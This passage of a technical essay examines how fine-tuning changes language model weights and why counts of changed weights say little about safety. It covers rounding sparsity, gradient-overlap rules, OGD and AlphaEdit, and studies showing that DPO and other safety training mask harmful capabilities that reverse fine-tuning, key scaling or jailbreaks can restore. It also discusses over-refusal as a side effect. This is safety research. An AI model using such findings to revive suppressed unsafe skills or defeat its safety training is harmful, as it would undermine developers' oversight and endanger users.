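Much of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fractional part, so neighbouring values differ by about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a weight w needs a change of roughly |w|/256 before its stored value moves, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Their learning rate was 0.000003, and because AdamW divides by √v, a typical update is about as large as the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. The update is therefore about 26 times too small to change the stored weight, and rounding returns it to its old value.

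If the weights are stored only in bfloat16, the update is permanently lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers who train this way need a larger learning rate to compensate. Developers usually keep a 32-bit master copy, add each update to it, and round the result to bfloat16 whenever the network runs. For the weight of 0.02, about 26 updates in the same direction would then be enough to change the rounded value. Weight decay at the rate given earlier would take about 13,000 steps to change it.

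In the *SparseRL-Sync* experiments, Hu and colleagues compared the share of weights that changed at each update during a GRPO run, depending on the number format:

| Number format | Share of weights changed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46 |
| FP16 (16 bits, 10 for the fraction) | 2.43 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 7 for the fraction) | 0.61 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07 |

Full fine-tuning thus updates nearly every parameter in the 32-bit copy, but more than 99 per cent of the weights that the model runs on stay the same from one update to the next. Different weights cross the threshold at different times, so more of them change over a whole run than in a single step. Rounding may also explain why the layer normalisation parameters change little. Many of these have values near 1, and a weight of 1 would need about 1,300 updates in the same direction to cross the threshold.

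### Why supervised fine-tuning changes more

Supervised fine-tuning generally uses bfloat16 too, so rounding alone can't explain why it changes so many more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. GRPO trains on the model's own responses, which already have a high probability, so they think the model needs little change. Supervised fine-tuning often uses text from other sources, which leaves more error to correct.

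They support this by swapping the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's outputs left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.8 per cent.

The problem with this explanation is that AdamW largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so a smaller error doesn't by itself lead to a much smaller update. The learning rate could be part of the answer. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower one to remain stable, and the public models in the comparison were not all trained at the same rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

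The consistency of the gradients could be another part of the explanation. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Small updates that keep pointing the same way eventually cross the rounding threshold, while unrelated ones largely cancel. This could be how the choice of data affects the number of weights that change, though none of these studies tested this directly.

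Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding amplifies the sparsity, but they argue that it cannot explain which weights change. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix from one layer, 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the pretrained model, arguing that each reinforcement learning step stays small and that the shape of the loss around the pretrained weights steers it away from the directions in which the matrices act most strongly.

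To test this, they rotated parts of the network in a way that left its outputs the same, and the extra overlap went away. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights help determine where changes appear. It also means that two networks that compute the same function can show different patterns of changed weights under the same kind of training, so the pattern cannot be a direct record of what either model learned. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reinforcement learning models from the same base and found that the two updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer, so runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways.

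### Sensitivity on the training prompts

Zhang and colleagues offer an account that applies to both supervised and reinforcement learning. It uses the diagonal Fisher information of a weight, F, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own responses depend on that weight. Let h be the slope of a response's log-probability with respect to the weight. F is the average of h² over training prompts and the model's responses to them. For reinforcement learning, the expected gradient g satisfies

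|g| ≤ s · √F

where s² is the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The proof has two steps. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so the average of h is zero, and subtracting the mean reward leaves the gradient unchanged. The gradient is then the average of the reward's deviation from its mean multiplied by h, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by s√F.

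If every response to each prompt gets the same reward, s and the gradient are both zero, as with tied groups in GRPO. If s is 0.5 and F is 0.000004, the expected gradient is at most 0.001. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of weights by F included 47.4 per cent of the top 1 per cent by gradient size. The bound applies to a single step and leaves out the optimiser, so it does not predict how far a weight will move over a whole run.

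F is an average over the training prompts. This matters for safety because a weight could strongly influence tool commands but hardly affect chat replies. In chat training, that weight would have a small F and a small expected gradient, even though it matters a great deal in deployment.

### What the count of changed weights measures

The choice of optimiser alone can make a several-hundredfold difference to how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no running averages. SGD changed about 0.01 per cent of the weights, while AdamW changed 8.7 per cent. Average scores on six mathematics and science tests were 55.8 per cent with SGD and 55.6 per cent with AdamW. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity, so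 many more weights changed, but task performance did not improve.

Most of these experiments tested mathematics or programming, so they do not show how many weights must change to make a particular unsafe behaviour rare. The number could well differ for refusals. But the count would still be a poor guide to safety, because it comes from comparing stored values from before and after training, without running the model on any input.

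Weight decay alone can change every weight in the 32-bit copy, so a high count of changed weights can occur without any safety training. Even a dense update computed from safety examples may leave another output exactly as it was, as happened with the tool request in the two-weight model. A low count is no more informative, because it may mean either that training hardly affected the model or that a few changes were enough. Very small updates can sometimes alter behaviour widely.

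The count of changed weights does measure how much data it takes to turn one saved model into another, and Miahi and Belilovsky use it this way. During reinforcement learning, they send only the changed bfloat16 values to the computers that generate text, which reduces the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving computer reconstructs the updated model exactly, including any tendency to send fraudulent emails through a mailbox tool, but the size of the file doesn't indicate whether the model has that tendency.

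## How an update on one input changes the output on another

For a small training step, one can calculate how a model's outputs change, even on inputs that were not in the batch. Comparing saved weights does not show this change.

### The first-order rule

Let f(x) be a single number that the model computes on input x, such as a score for taking an unsafe action. Training on x uses a loss that depends on the weights only through f(x). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ℓ′ · ∇f(x). Here ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and ∇f(x) lists the rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by

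Δθ = −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x)

Now take a second input, x′, that training did not sample. A small change in the weights changes its output by about ∇f(x′) · Δθ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Substituting the step gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · ℓ′

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

K is the gradient overlap of the two inputs, known as the (empirical) neural tangent kernel. The untrained input x′ enters the rule only through K. If training lowers the output on x, it also lowers the output on any x′ with a positive overlap, raises it where the overlap is negative, and leaves it unchanged where the overlap is zero.

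The overlap is a sum with one term for each trained parameter. Training more parameters adds terms, but these can be positive or negative, so the total may grow, shrink or become zero. In the earlier two-weight model, the terms for the chat request (1, 1) and the tool request (1, −1) were 1 and −1. They summed to zero, so training both weights left the tool request's score unchanged. Freezing w₂ removed the −1 term, so the tool request's score fell.

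### One step, four inputs

A second two-weight example includes all three signs. The unsafe-action score is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a higher score makes the unsafe action more likely. The weights start at (3, 1). Training samples only the input a = (1, 1) and pushes its score towards zero, with loss f(a)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.5.

The score on a is 3 + 1 = 4, and for this loss ℓ′ equals the score. The gradient is therefore 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 4). Half of that is 2, so both weights fall by 2, to (1, −1). For this model ∇f(x) is just x, which makes the overlap of two inputs their inner product. The rule predicts a change of −0.5 × 4 × K, or −2K:

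| Input | Overlap with a | Predicted change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 1), trained | 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| b = (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c = (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| d = (1, −2) | −1 | +2 | 1 | 3 |

The predictions are exact because the model is linear. Every weight changed by the same amount, yet the step had no effect on b, helped on c and made the model less safe on d. The score on d went from the lowest of the four before training to the highest afterwards.

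More steps on a would not help with b. In a linear model, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so training on a alone can only move them along the direction (1, 1), which is at right angles to b. In general, n training inputs can move the weights of a linear model in at most n independent directions. With a billion weights and 10,000 examples, the weights would stay fixed in nearly all directions, even if every individual weight changed. This count does not carry over directly to a language model, which has many outputs for each input and whose gradients change during training.

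### The rule for language models

A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the rule needs two more ingredients. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, supply them with a decomposition into three factors. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full derivation. After a small step on context x with target token y, the log-probabilities at another context x′ change by

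Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, given by the vector of predicted token probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere. K is now a matrix of overlaps between the logits at x′ and the logits at x. A subtracts a weighted average from the result, using the model's current probabilities at x′ as weights, so that the new probabilities still sum to one.

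Suppose the model can choose among only three tokens, which begin a compliant answer, a refusal and a clarifying question. At x it gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is the refusal, so G is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Let each logit at x′ have an overlap of 1 with the same logit at x and 0 with the others, and let η be 0.1. The logits at x′ then change by −0.07, +0.08 and −0.01. If the probabilities at x′ were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average of these changes is −0.004. Subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of −0.066, +0.084 and −0.006, so the probability of a refusal at x′ rises from 0.40 to about 0.43. If the overlaps of 1 were −1 instead, that probability would fall by about as much, even though the training example was a correct refusal.

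A positive overlap can also cause over-refusal. If x is a harmful request and x′ is a harmless one that resembles it, training the model to refuse x makes it more likely to refuse x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the three-factor rule to study this problem. It considers only the first token of the response because the change at each token of a response is a sum of effects from all the tokens of the training response, which makes the full rule more complicated.

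### What Ren and Sutherland found

The thesis first demonstrates the rule on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One large step on an image of a 4 made the label "4" more probable for both that image and an image of a 9, but hardly changed the output for an image of a 0. Ren sorts pairs of training examples into interchangeable pairs, orthogonal pairs, in which the examples have little influence on each other, and contradictory pairs, in which learning one example lowers the model's confidence on the other. The last two correspond to b and d in the two-weight example.

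Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probability of the trained response and of other responses that the loss did not include for that prompt. Under supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the trained response rose throughout. Rephrasings of it became more probable at first and less probable later, while ungrammatical strings became less probable from the start.

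They explain these curves by two opposing effects. Training on a response raises the probability of others that overlap highly with it, but because probabilities must sum to one, it also pushes every other response down. As the model learns the trained response, the gap G shrinks and the upward effect weakens until the downward one is stronger. Strings with little overlap are only pushed down. Early in training, the upward effect also made less suitable answers more likely, which the thesis suggests is one reason supervised fine-tuning may be insufficient for alignment.

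Another tracked response was the correct answer to a different training question. Its probability rose throughout training, although it did not fit the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers question A with phrases it learned for question B. If the two prompts overlap strongly, learning the right answer to B also makes that answer more likely after A.

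These results fit the rule, but they don't test it independently for language models. For instance, the small overlap for the ungrammatical strings is inferred from how different they look from the trained response. The models were also small by current standards.

### Penalising an unsafe answer

When training lowers the probability of bad answers, the rule leads to what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. In their simplified model, only the last layer learns, and a step reverses the sign of G to make one token less probable. Most of the probability that token loses goes to whichever other token was most probable. Tokens with low probabilities tend to become even less probable, although the step did not penalise them.

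For example, suppose the model begins one kind of unsafe answer with probability 0.90, a refusal with probability 0.09 and a second kind of unsafe answer with probability 0.01. A training step penalises only the second kind of unsafe answer. If the step size and the overlap multiply to 1, the reversed gap adds 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99 to the three logits, and the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The step made the penalised answer less likely, but it also roughly halved the chance of a refusal and made the more common unsafe answer even more likely. This side effect is worst when the penalised answer was already unlikely.

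DPO penalises one response and rewards another at the same time. Ren calculates that the squeezing cancels in the simplified model if the penalty and the reward act in exactly the same context. In practice, two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ, so the cancellation weakens from there. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain an earlier observation that running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely. In GRPO experiments on mathematics, Ren and other collaborators found that harmful penalties often fell on correct steps inside a wrong answer.

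### Orthogonal gradient descent

In a deep network, developers can deliberately produce the same result as the unchanged score on b, which looks like a coincidence of the numbers. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, OGD, intended to train a network on a new task without damaging its performance on earlier ones.

1. After training on task A, compute ∇f for a sample of task A's examples, where f is the logit of the correct label, and store these gradients.
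2. Turn the stored gradients into a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, by subtracting from each one its components along those before it.
3. For each batch from task B, compute the loss gradient g as usual, and subtract its component along every stored direction. Call the result g̃.
4. Update the weights with −η · g̃.

Since g̃ is perpendicular to the stored gradients, the first-order rule gives a change of zero on the stored examples. A small enough step still reduces the loss on task B, because the inner product of −g̃ with g is −‖g̃‖², which is negative unless the subtraction removes the entire gradient.

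In the two-weight example, suppose the developers want to train on a without changing the score on d = (1, −2). The original gradient is (4, 4), and its component along d is (−0.8, 1.6). Subtracting this component leaves (4.8, 2.4), so the weights go from (3, 1) to (0.6, −0.2). The score on a falls from 4 to 0.4, and the score on d stays at 1 even though both weights changed.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on sequences of five tasks made from handwritten digits, using a small network and 200 stored gradients per task. They measured accuracy on the first task, on images the network had not trained on, after it had trained on all five (in per cent):

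| Version of the tasks | Ordinary gradient descent | OGD | Training on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different shuffling of the pixels for each task | 60.6 | 79.5 | 93.2 |
| A different rotation for each task | 62.9 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| Two different digits for each task | 88.2 | 98.6 | 99.6 |

OGD preserved much of what ordinary training lost. It protected test images as well as the stored ones, presumably because their gradients were similar. The protection was incomplete, partly because 200 gradients cannot represent a whole task and partly because the stored gradients, taken at the end of task A, become outdated as the weights change. OGD also worked less well at high learning rates, and every method tested failed badly when the tasks were very dissimilar, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

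Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients of the network's output rather than the loss, because the loss gradient nearly vanishes once the network has learned an example well. The output gradient of a well-learned refusal can still be large, so later training on other data can undo the refusal.

The method also preserves whatever outputs the developers choose to store, good or bad. If the stored examples included an unsafe response, later safety training with OGD could change nearly every weight and still leave that response almost as likely as before.

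### Null-space editing

Knowledge editing uses the same idea to change individual facts in a language model, such as who holds an office. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats certain weight matrices as a memory. The input to such a matrix W is a key vector k that encodes a subject and a relation, and the output W·k encodes the answer. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that some keys give new answers.

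To protect other facts, they collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix M. They then find the directions at right angles to all of those columns, known as the null space, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. P·M is zero, so

(W + Δ·P) · M = W·M + Δ·(P·M) = W·M

The edited matrix produces the same output as before for every protected key. Because the matrix acts linearly, this holds for edits of any size, whereas OGD's guarantee applies only to small steps. In the two-weight example, if the weights (3, 1) form a one-row matrix and b is the only protected key, P turns every edit into a multiple of (1, 1), such as the earlier step that lowered both weights by 2.

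In a real model, the protected keys usually extend a little in every direction, so there is almost never an exact null space. Fang and colleagues therefore keep the directions in which the keys are weakest, those with eigenvalues of M·Mᵀ below 0.01. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the original for 98.9 per cent of the edited facts. A score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9 per cent. With MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection, the score was 51.6 per cent. The edits evidently still affected facts whose keys the projection did not fully protect.

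Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same editing scores with the original code. When they extended the test to 10,000 edits, performance held up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage over the unprojected method was uneven on newer model families. They note that the null space has a limited number of dimensions and that the calculation uses one fixed sample of knowledge.

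In the tests, large numbers of edits also worsened the model's refusals, even though the edits concerned only facts. The projection protects keys taken from Wikipedia and does not represent how the model should respond to a dangerous request. Some edits probably overlapped with whatever produces refusals, though the tests do not identify the cause.

### Changing every weight without changing the function

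OGD and AlphaEdit hold outputs steady on selected inputs. In a network with ReLU units, one can change the weights and keep the output the same on every possible input. A unit with incoming weight u, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes

v · max(0, u·x + b)

Doubling u and b doubles the value inside the brackets, and so doubles the unit's output when that value is positive. Halving v cancels this exactly. With u = 1, b = 3 and v = 4, the input x = 2 gives 4 × 5 = 20. After the rescaling, it gives 2 × 10 = 20.

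Applying the rescaling to every unit in a network with one hidden layer changes every non-zero weight by at least half its size, except for any bias on the final output. In a deeper network, doubling a weight between two hidden layers as an incoming weight and halving it as an outgoing one would cancel out, so each layer needs a different factor. The exact version requires ReLU, but many current language models multiply each unit's activation by a separate linear term, whose weights can be rescaled in the same way.

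Ordinary training does not drift far in these directions, because the loss is flat along them and the gradient has no component there. The rescaling matters more for its effect on later updates, since two networks that agree on every input can respond in opposite ways to the same training step.

For example, the unit above outputs 8 on x′ = −1 both before and after the rescaling. The overlap between x = 2 and x′ is the sum of one term for each of v, u and b. These terms are 10, −32 and 16 before the rescaling, which sum to −6, and 40, −8 and 4 afterwards, which sum to 36. A gradient step on x with loss f²/2 and a learning rate of 0.001 pushes the output on x towards zero in both networks. The same step raises the output on x′ from 8 to about 8.11 in the original network and lowers it to about 7.27 in the rescaled one. The two networks behave identically before the step, so no test of their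 behaviour at that point could have revealed this difference.

### Where the rule stops holding

The first-order rule ignores terms that grow with the square of the step. In the original network of the last example, it predicts that a learning rate of 0.02 would raise the output on x′ from 8 to 10.4, but the output actually falls to 7.2. Fine-tuning uses much smaller steps, but it takes thousands of them, and the overlap changes as the weights do. In the digit experiments, Ren found that the overlaps changed a good deal during training, while the ranking of which digits most influenced which others stayed fairly stable after about the first 30 passes through the data.

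Adam and its variant AdamW also change the rule because they rescale each parameter's update separately, which weights the terms of the overlap differently. This can undo a projection. In the OGD example, the corrected gradient for protecting d was (4.8, 2.4). Adam's first step makes both entries about the same size, so a step of 1 would move the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 0) and double the score on d from 1 to 2. Developers could apply the projection after Adam's rescaling instead, but the proof that the step reduces the loss would no longer apply. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain gradient descent and left Adam to future work. Momentum and weight decay also change the update in ways that the rule for a single example leaves out.

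The gradients for two inputs rarely have an overlap of exactly zero. Even two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, and the gradients of a real network are far from random, since every input passes through many of the same weights. But an unsafe behaviour can survive training when the overlap is small but not zero. In a linear model, if an untrained input's overlap with the trained input a is 1 per cent of a's overlap with itself, training that lowers the score on a by 4 lowers the score on the untrained input by only 0.04.

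### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

If the gradients hardly changed during fine-tuning, the rule would hold for the whole run as well as for single steps. One could then compute the overlaps before training and use them to predict where the effects would spread. Researchers call this the linear or lazy regime. Mathematicians have proved that networks approach it as their layers become infinitely wide, but that doesn't establish whether a language model of finite size stays in this regime during fine-tuning.

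Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show how to push fine-tuning towards this regime. They add a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained model's list of weights. They prove that after training time t the weights have moved by at most

C · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where C depends on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights and on how large the initial error is. With C = 2 and λ = 0.1, the bound never exceeds 20. Without the penalty it is simply C·t, which reaches 200 by t = 100 and keeps growing. Staying near the starting weights keeps the gradients close to their original values, and this in turn limits the gap between the real model and its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty, however, prevents the model from learning the task.

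Despite the paper's title, its result is about fine-tuning with an added penalty. As the paper notes, earlier work by Malladi and colleagues found linear behaviour in some fine-tuning runs and not in others. The paper's theorems assume a squared-error loss, and the bound on the gap between the two models still grows with training time. Its experiments use LoRA. Malladi and colleagues also bounded the difference between the overlaps under LoRA and under full fine-tuning, so in the linear regime the two methods may spread an example's effects in similar ways, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights.

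The theorems of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues are also hard to apply to safety, because they bound the approximation error on the fine-tuning examples. Predicting the model's output on a tool request that training never sampled would require a similar bound for that request, as well as its overlap with the training data. Developers can compute the overlap only once they have the request, and at that point they could just run the model on it.

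## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

A safety loss scores only the network's outputs. Because the network computes those outputs in stages, training can often lower the loss by changing how a late stage uses an earlier result, while the earlier computation stays nearly the same. The unsafe output then becomes rare on the training inputs, but a small internal change would bring it back.

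### A skill and a switch

Consider a network with two weights in sequence. The first, u, multiplies the input x to give h = u·x, and the second, v, multiplies h to give the output v·h. Here u stands for a skill, such as composing a convincing fraudulent email, and v for how much of that skill reaches the output. With u = 10, v = 1 and a single training input, x = 1, the output is 10. The loss is half the squared output, so it is lowest when the output is zero.

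By the chain rule, the gradient for v is the output times u, or 100, and the gradient for u is the output times v, or 10. One step of size 0.01 changes both weights, leaving v = 0 and u = 9.9. The output is now exactly zero, but the skill has lost only 1 per cent of its strength. Further steps would change neither weight, because the loss has reached its minimum.

If the starting values were swapped, with u = 1 and v = 10, the same step would set u to zero, removing the skill, and leave v at 9.9. Both outcomes satisfy the loss equally well, so we have to look inside a trained network to find out which occurred.

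One way to check whether a skill survived fine-tuning is to retrain it, because fast relearning is evidence that it did. Suppose the target output is 10 again. From u = 9.9 and v = 0, one step of the same size raises the output from 0 to 9.8. In a network that never had the skill, with u = 0.1 and v = 1, one step raises the output only from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for skills that survived fine-tuning in small models whose abilities they could specify in advance. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained others, with about 3 million parameters, on strings of letters generated by a set of rules called a formal grammar. In the main task,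 the model first learned to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count b.

In some of the fine-tuning data for the task of counting b's, each string had exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right on this data by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 8 for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but it also gives 8 for a string with seven a's and three b's, where the correct answer is 3. Jain and colleagues call the extra step of adding one a wrapper, a small learned change that alters how a capability is used but leaves the capability itself in place.

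One definition of a capability is based on what can be read from a model's activations. A model can count occurrences of "a" if a linear function of the activations at some layer gives the right number for every input that asks for this count. By this definition, a model that always outputs the count plus one still has the capability.

In the grammar-trained models that relied on the shortcut, researchers searched for the neurons whose removal most improved accuracy on the original task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the counting of a, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. The compiled models have easily readable attention patterns, which show where in the text a model draws information from, and these models still attended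 to the a's after fine-tuning at a low rate.

The pruning and probe results leave some doubt, because the pruning search used data from the old task, which made it a kind of optimisation for that task, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the model's output, using reverse fine-tuning. They trained the fine-tuned model on its original task again and counted the steps until it succeeded.

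The speed of recovery depended on how well pretraining had prepared the model for the new task. When pretraining had often included counting b, fine-tuning could draw on a skill that gave correct answers on all strings (a "strongly relevant capability"), and the models relearned to count a within about 100 to 1,000 steps. When only one pretraining example in 1,000 had asked for b, the model mostly had the add-one shortcut (a "weakly relevant capability"), and recovery took about 3,000 steps. A baseline model that had learned to count b and then had to learn to count a for the first time needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

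The advantage over the baseline is therefore large in the strongly relevant case and modest in the other. Safety training probably resembles the strongly relevant case more closely, because it can draw on an existing skill. Experiments by Qi and colleagues that forced responses to open with a refusal showed that base models can already continue one.

### Stories without plot twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the reverse fine-tuning test with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories labelled with features such as dialogue or a twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. A classifier judged what share of the stories contained a twist (in per cent):

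| Model | Before reverse fine-tuning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories filtered to exclude twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Fine-tuned with filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The model in the second row is a better comparison than the filtered model, because the filtered model still wrote twists 44 per cent of the time before the reverse training began. The second-row model started level with the control and was well ahead after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so the surviving skill made relearning faster without raising the final rate.

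The percentages may also be based on very few stories. All but one of the percentages in the table are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, as we would expect from samples of 16. In that case, the 56 and 31 per cent after 30 steps would be nine stories and five. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

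### Larger learning rates

Jain and colleagues write in their summary that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". This holds best at low learning rates. In the grammar experiments, they used a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe recovered the number of a's less accurately in models with only a weakly relevant skill. In the compiled models, a larger learning rate could redirect attention away from the a's, but only when the fine-tuning data offered no shortcut. A larger rate also removed somewhat more information about twists from the TinyStories models.

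Fine-tuning can damage a skill, and whether it did in these experiments depended on the learning rate, the earlier training and the fine-tuning data. Every weight could change at either learning rate, so being able to change them all doesn't explain the different outcomes. Jain and colleagues point out that low rates are common in practice, which makes wrappers the more likely result, though their models were tiny and the skills narrow.

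### Toxic text after preference training

Evidence from something closer to safety training came a few weeks later. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. They concentrated on the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each of which adds up the contributions of 4,096 units:

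MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

Here x is the model's internal state at one position in the text. The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly unit i responds to x, through the activation function σ, and the unit then adds the value vector vᵢ to x. A value vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find the units that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on more than 500,000 labelled comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of insults and obscenities. On prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the model's final internal state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

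DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic value vectors or any other part of the network. The cosine similarity between each part's weights before and after training was above 0.99. The toxic units responded less strongly because small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the internal state, x, away from the toxic keys. For example, if the offset takes x · k from 2 to −1, where k is a unit's key, this model's activation function gives −0.16 instead of 1.95. The unit then contributes almost nothing, although its key and value vector are the same as before.

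The offset came from a very large number of units. Most units in GPT-2 have a small negative activation on any input. Training shifted their value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying by the negative activations reversed these shifts so that they pointed in the direction of the offset. In the letter-counting models, by contrast, only a few neurons made up the wrapper. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model may discourage large local changes, but they did not test this.

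They also reversed the effect of DPO by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten, which brought the score back up to 0.458. They interpret this as enlarging the region of internal states that triggers those units. But multiplying a key by ten makes the unit respond about ten times as strongly wherever it was already active, without changing which states give a positive x · k. The result shows that the vectors can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO had worked by avoiding them, since amplifying seven toxic vectors could make a model toxic whatever the source of its original toxicity.

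Later work found that the toxic units explain only a small part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) took four pre-DPO models and set their toxic units to the average activations those units have after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these units, this change alone should have reduced toxicity nearly as much. With the 256 most toxic units, it achieved 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

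Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP units. In each model, 52 to 58 per cent of the units came to contribute less to toxicity and the rest more. When Yang and colleagues transferred only the shifts that reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell nearly as far as it had under DPO, or further.

DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged in these newer models too, so the later study still supports the view that DPO suppressed toxic text without erasing the means of producing it. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network could expose them. They infer this from how widely the shifts are spread, but a wide spread could instead make the safeguard robust, since no small group of neurons would be essential to it.

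### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Safety training may also reorganise the machinery that produces harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights on which such answers depend in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen2.5 models. They first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of each model. With L as the loss −log p of such an answer, they gave each weight W the score

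I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over the answers. To first order, setting W to zero changes the loss by −I(W). If W = 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. They selected the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing random weights of similar size did not. The pruned models went back to refusing even when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions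 for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer appear to depend on some of the same weights.

General benchmark scores mostly held up, with the largest drop in instruction following. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

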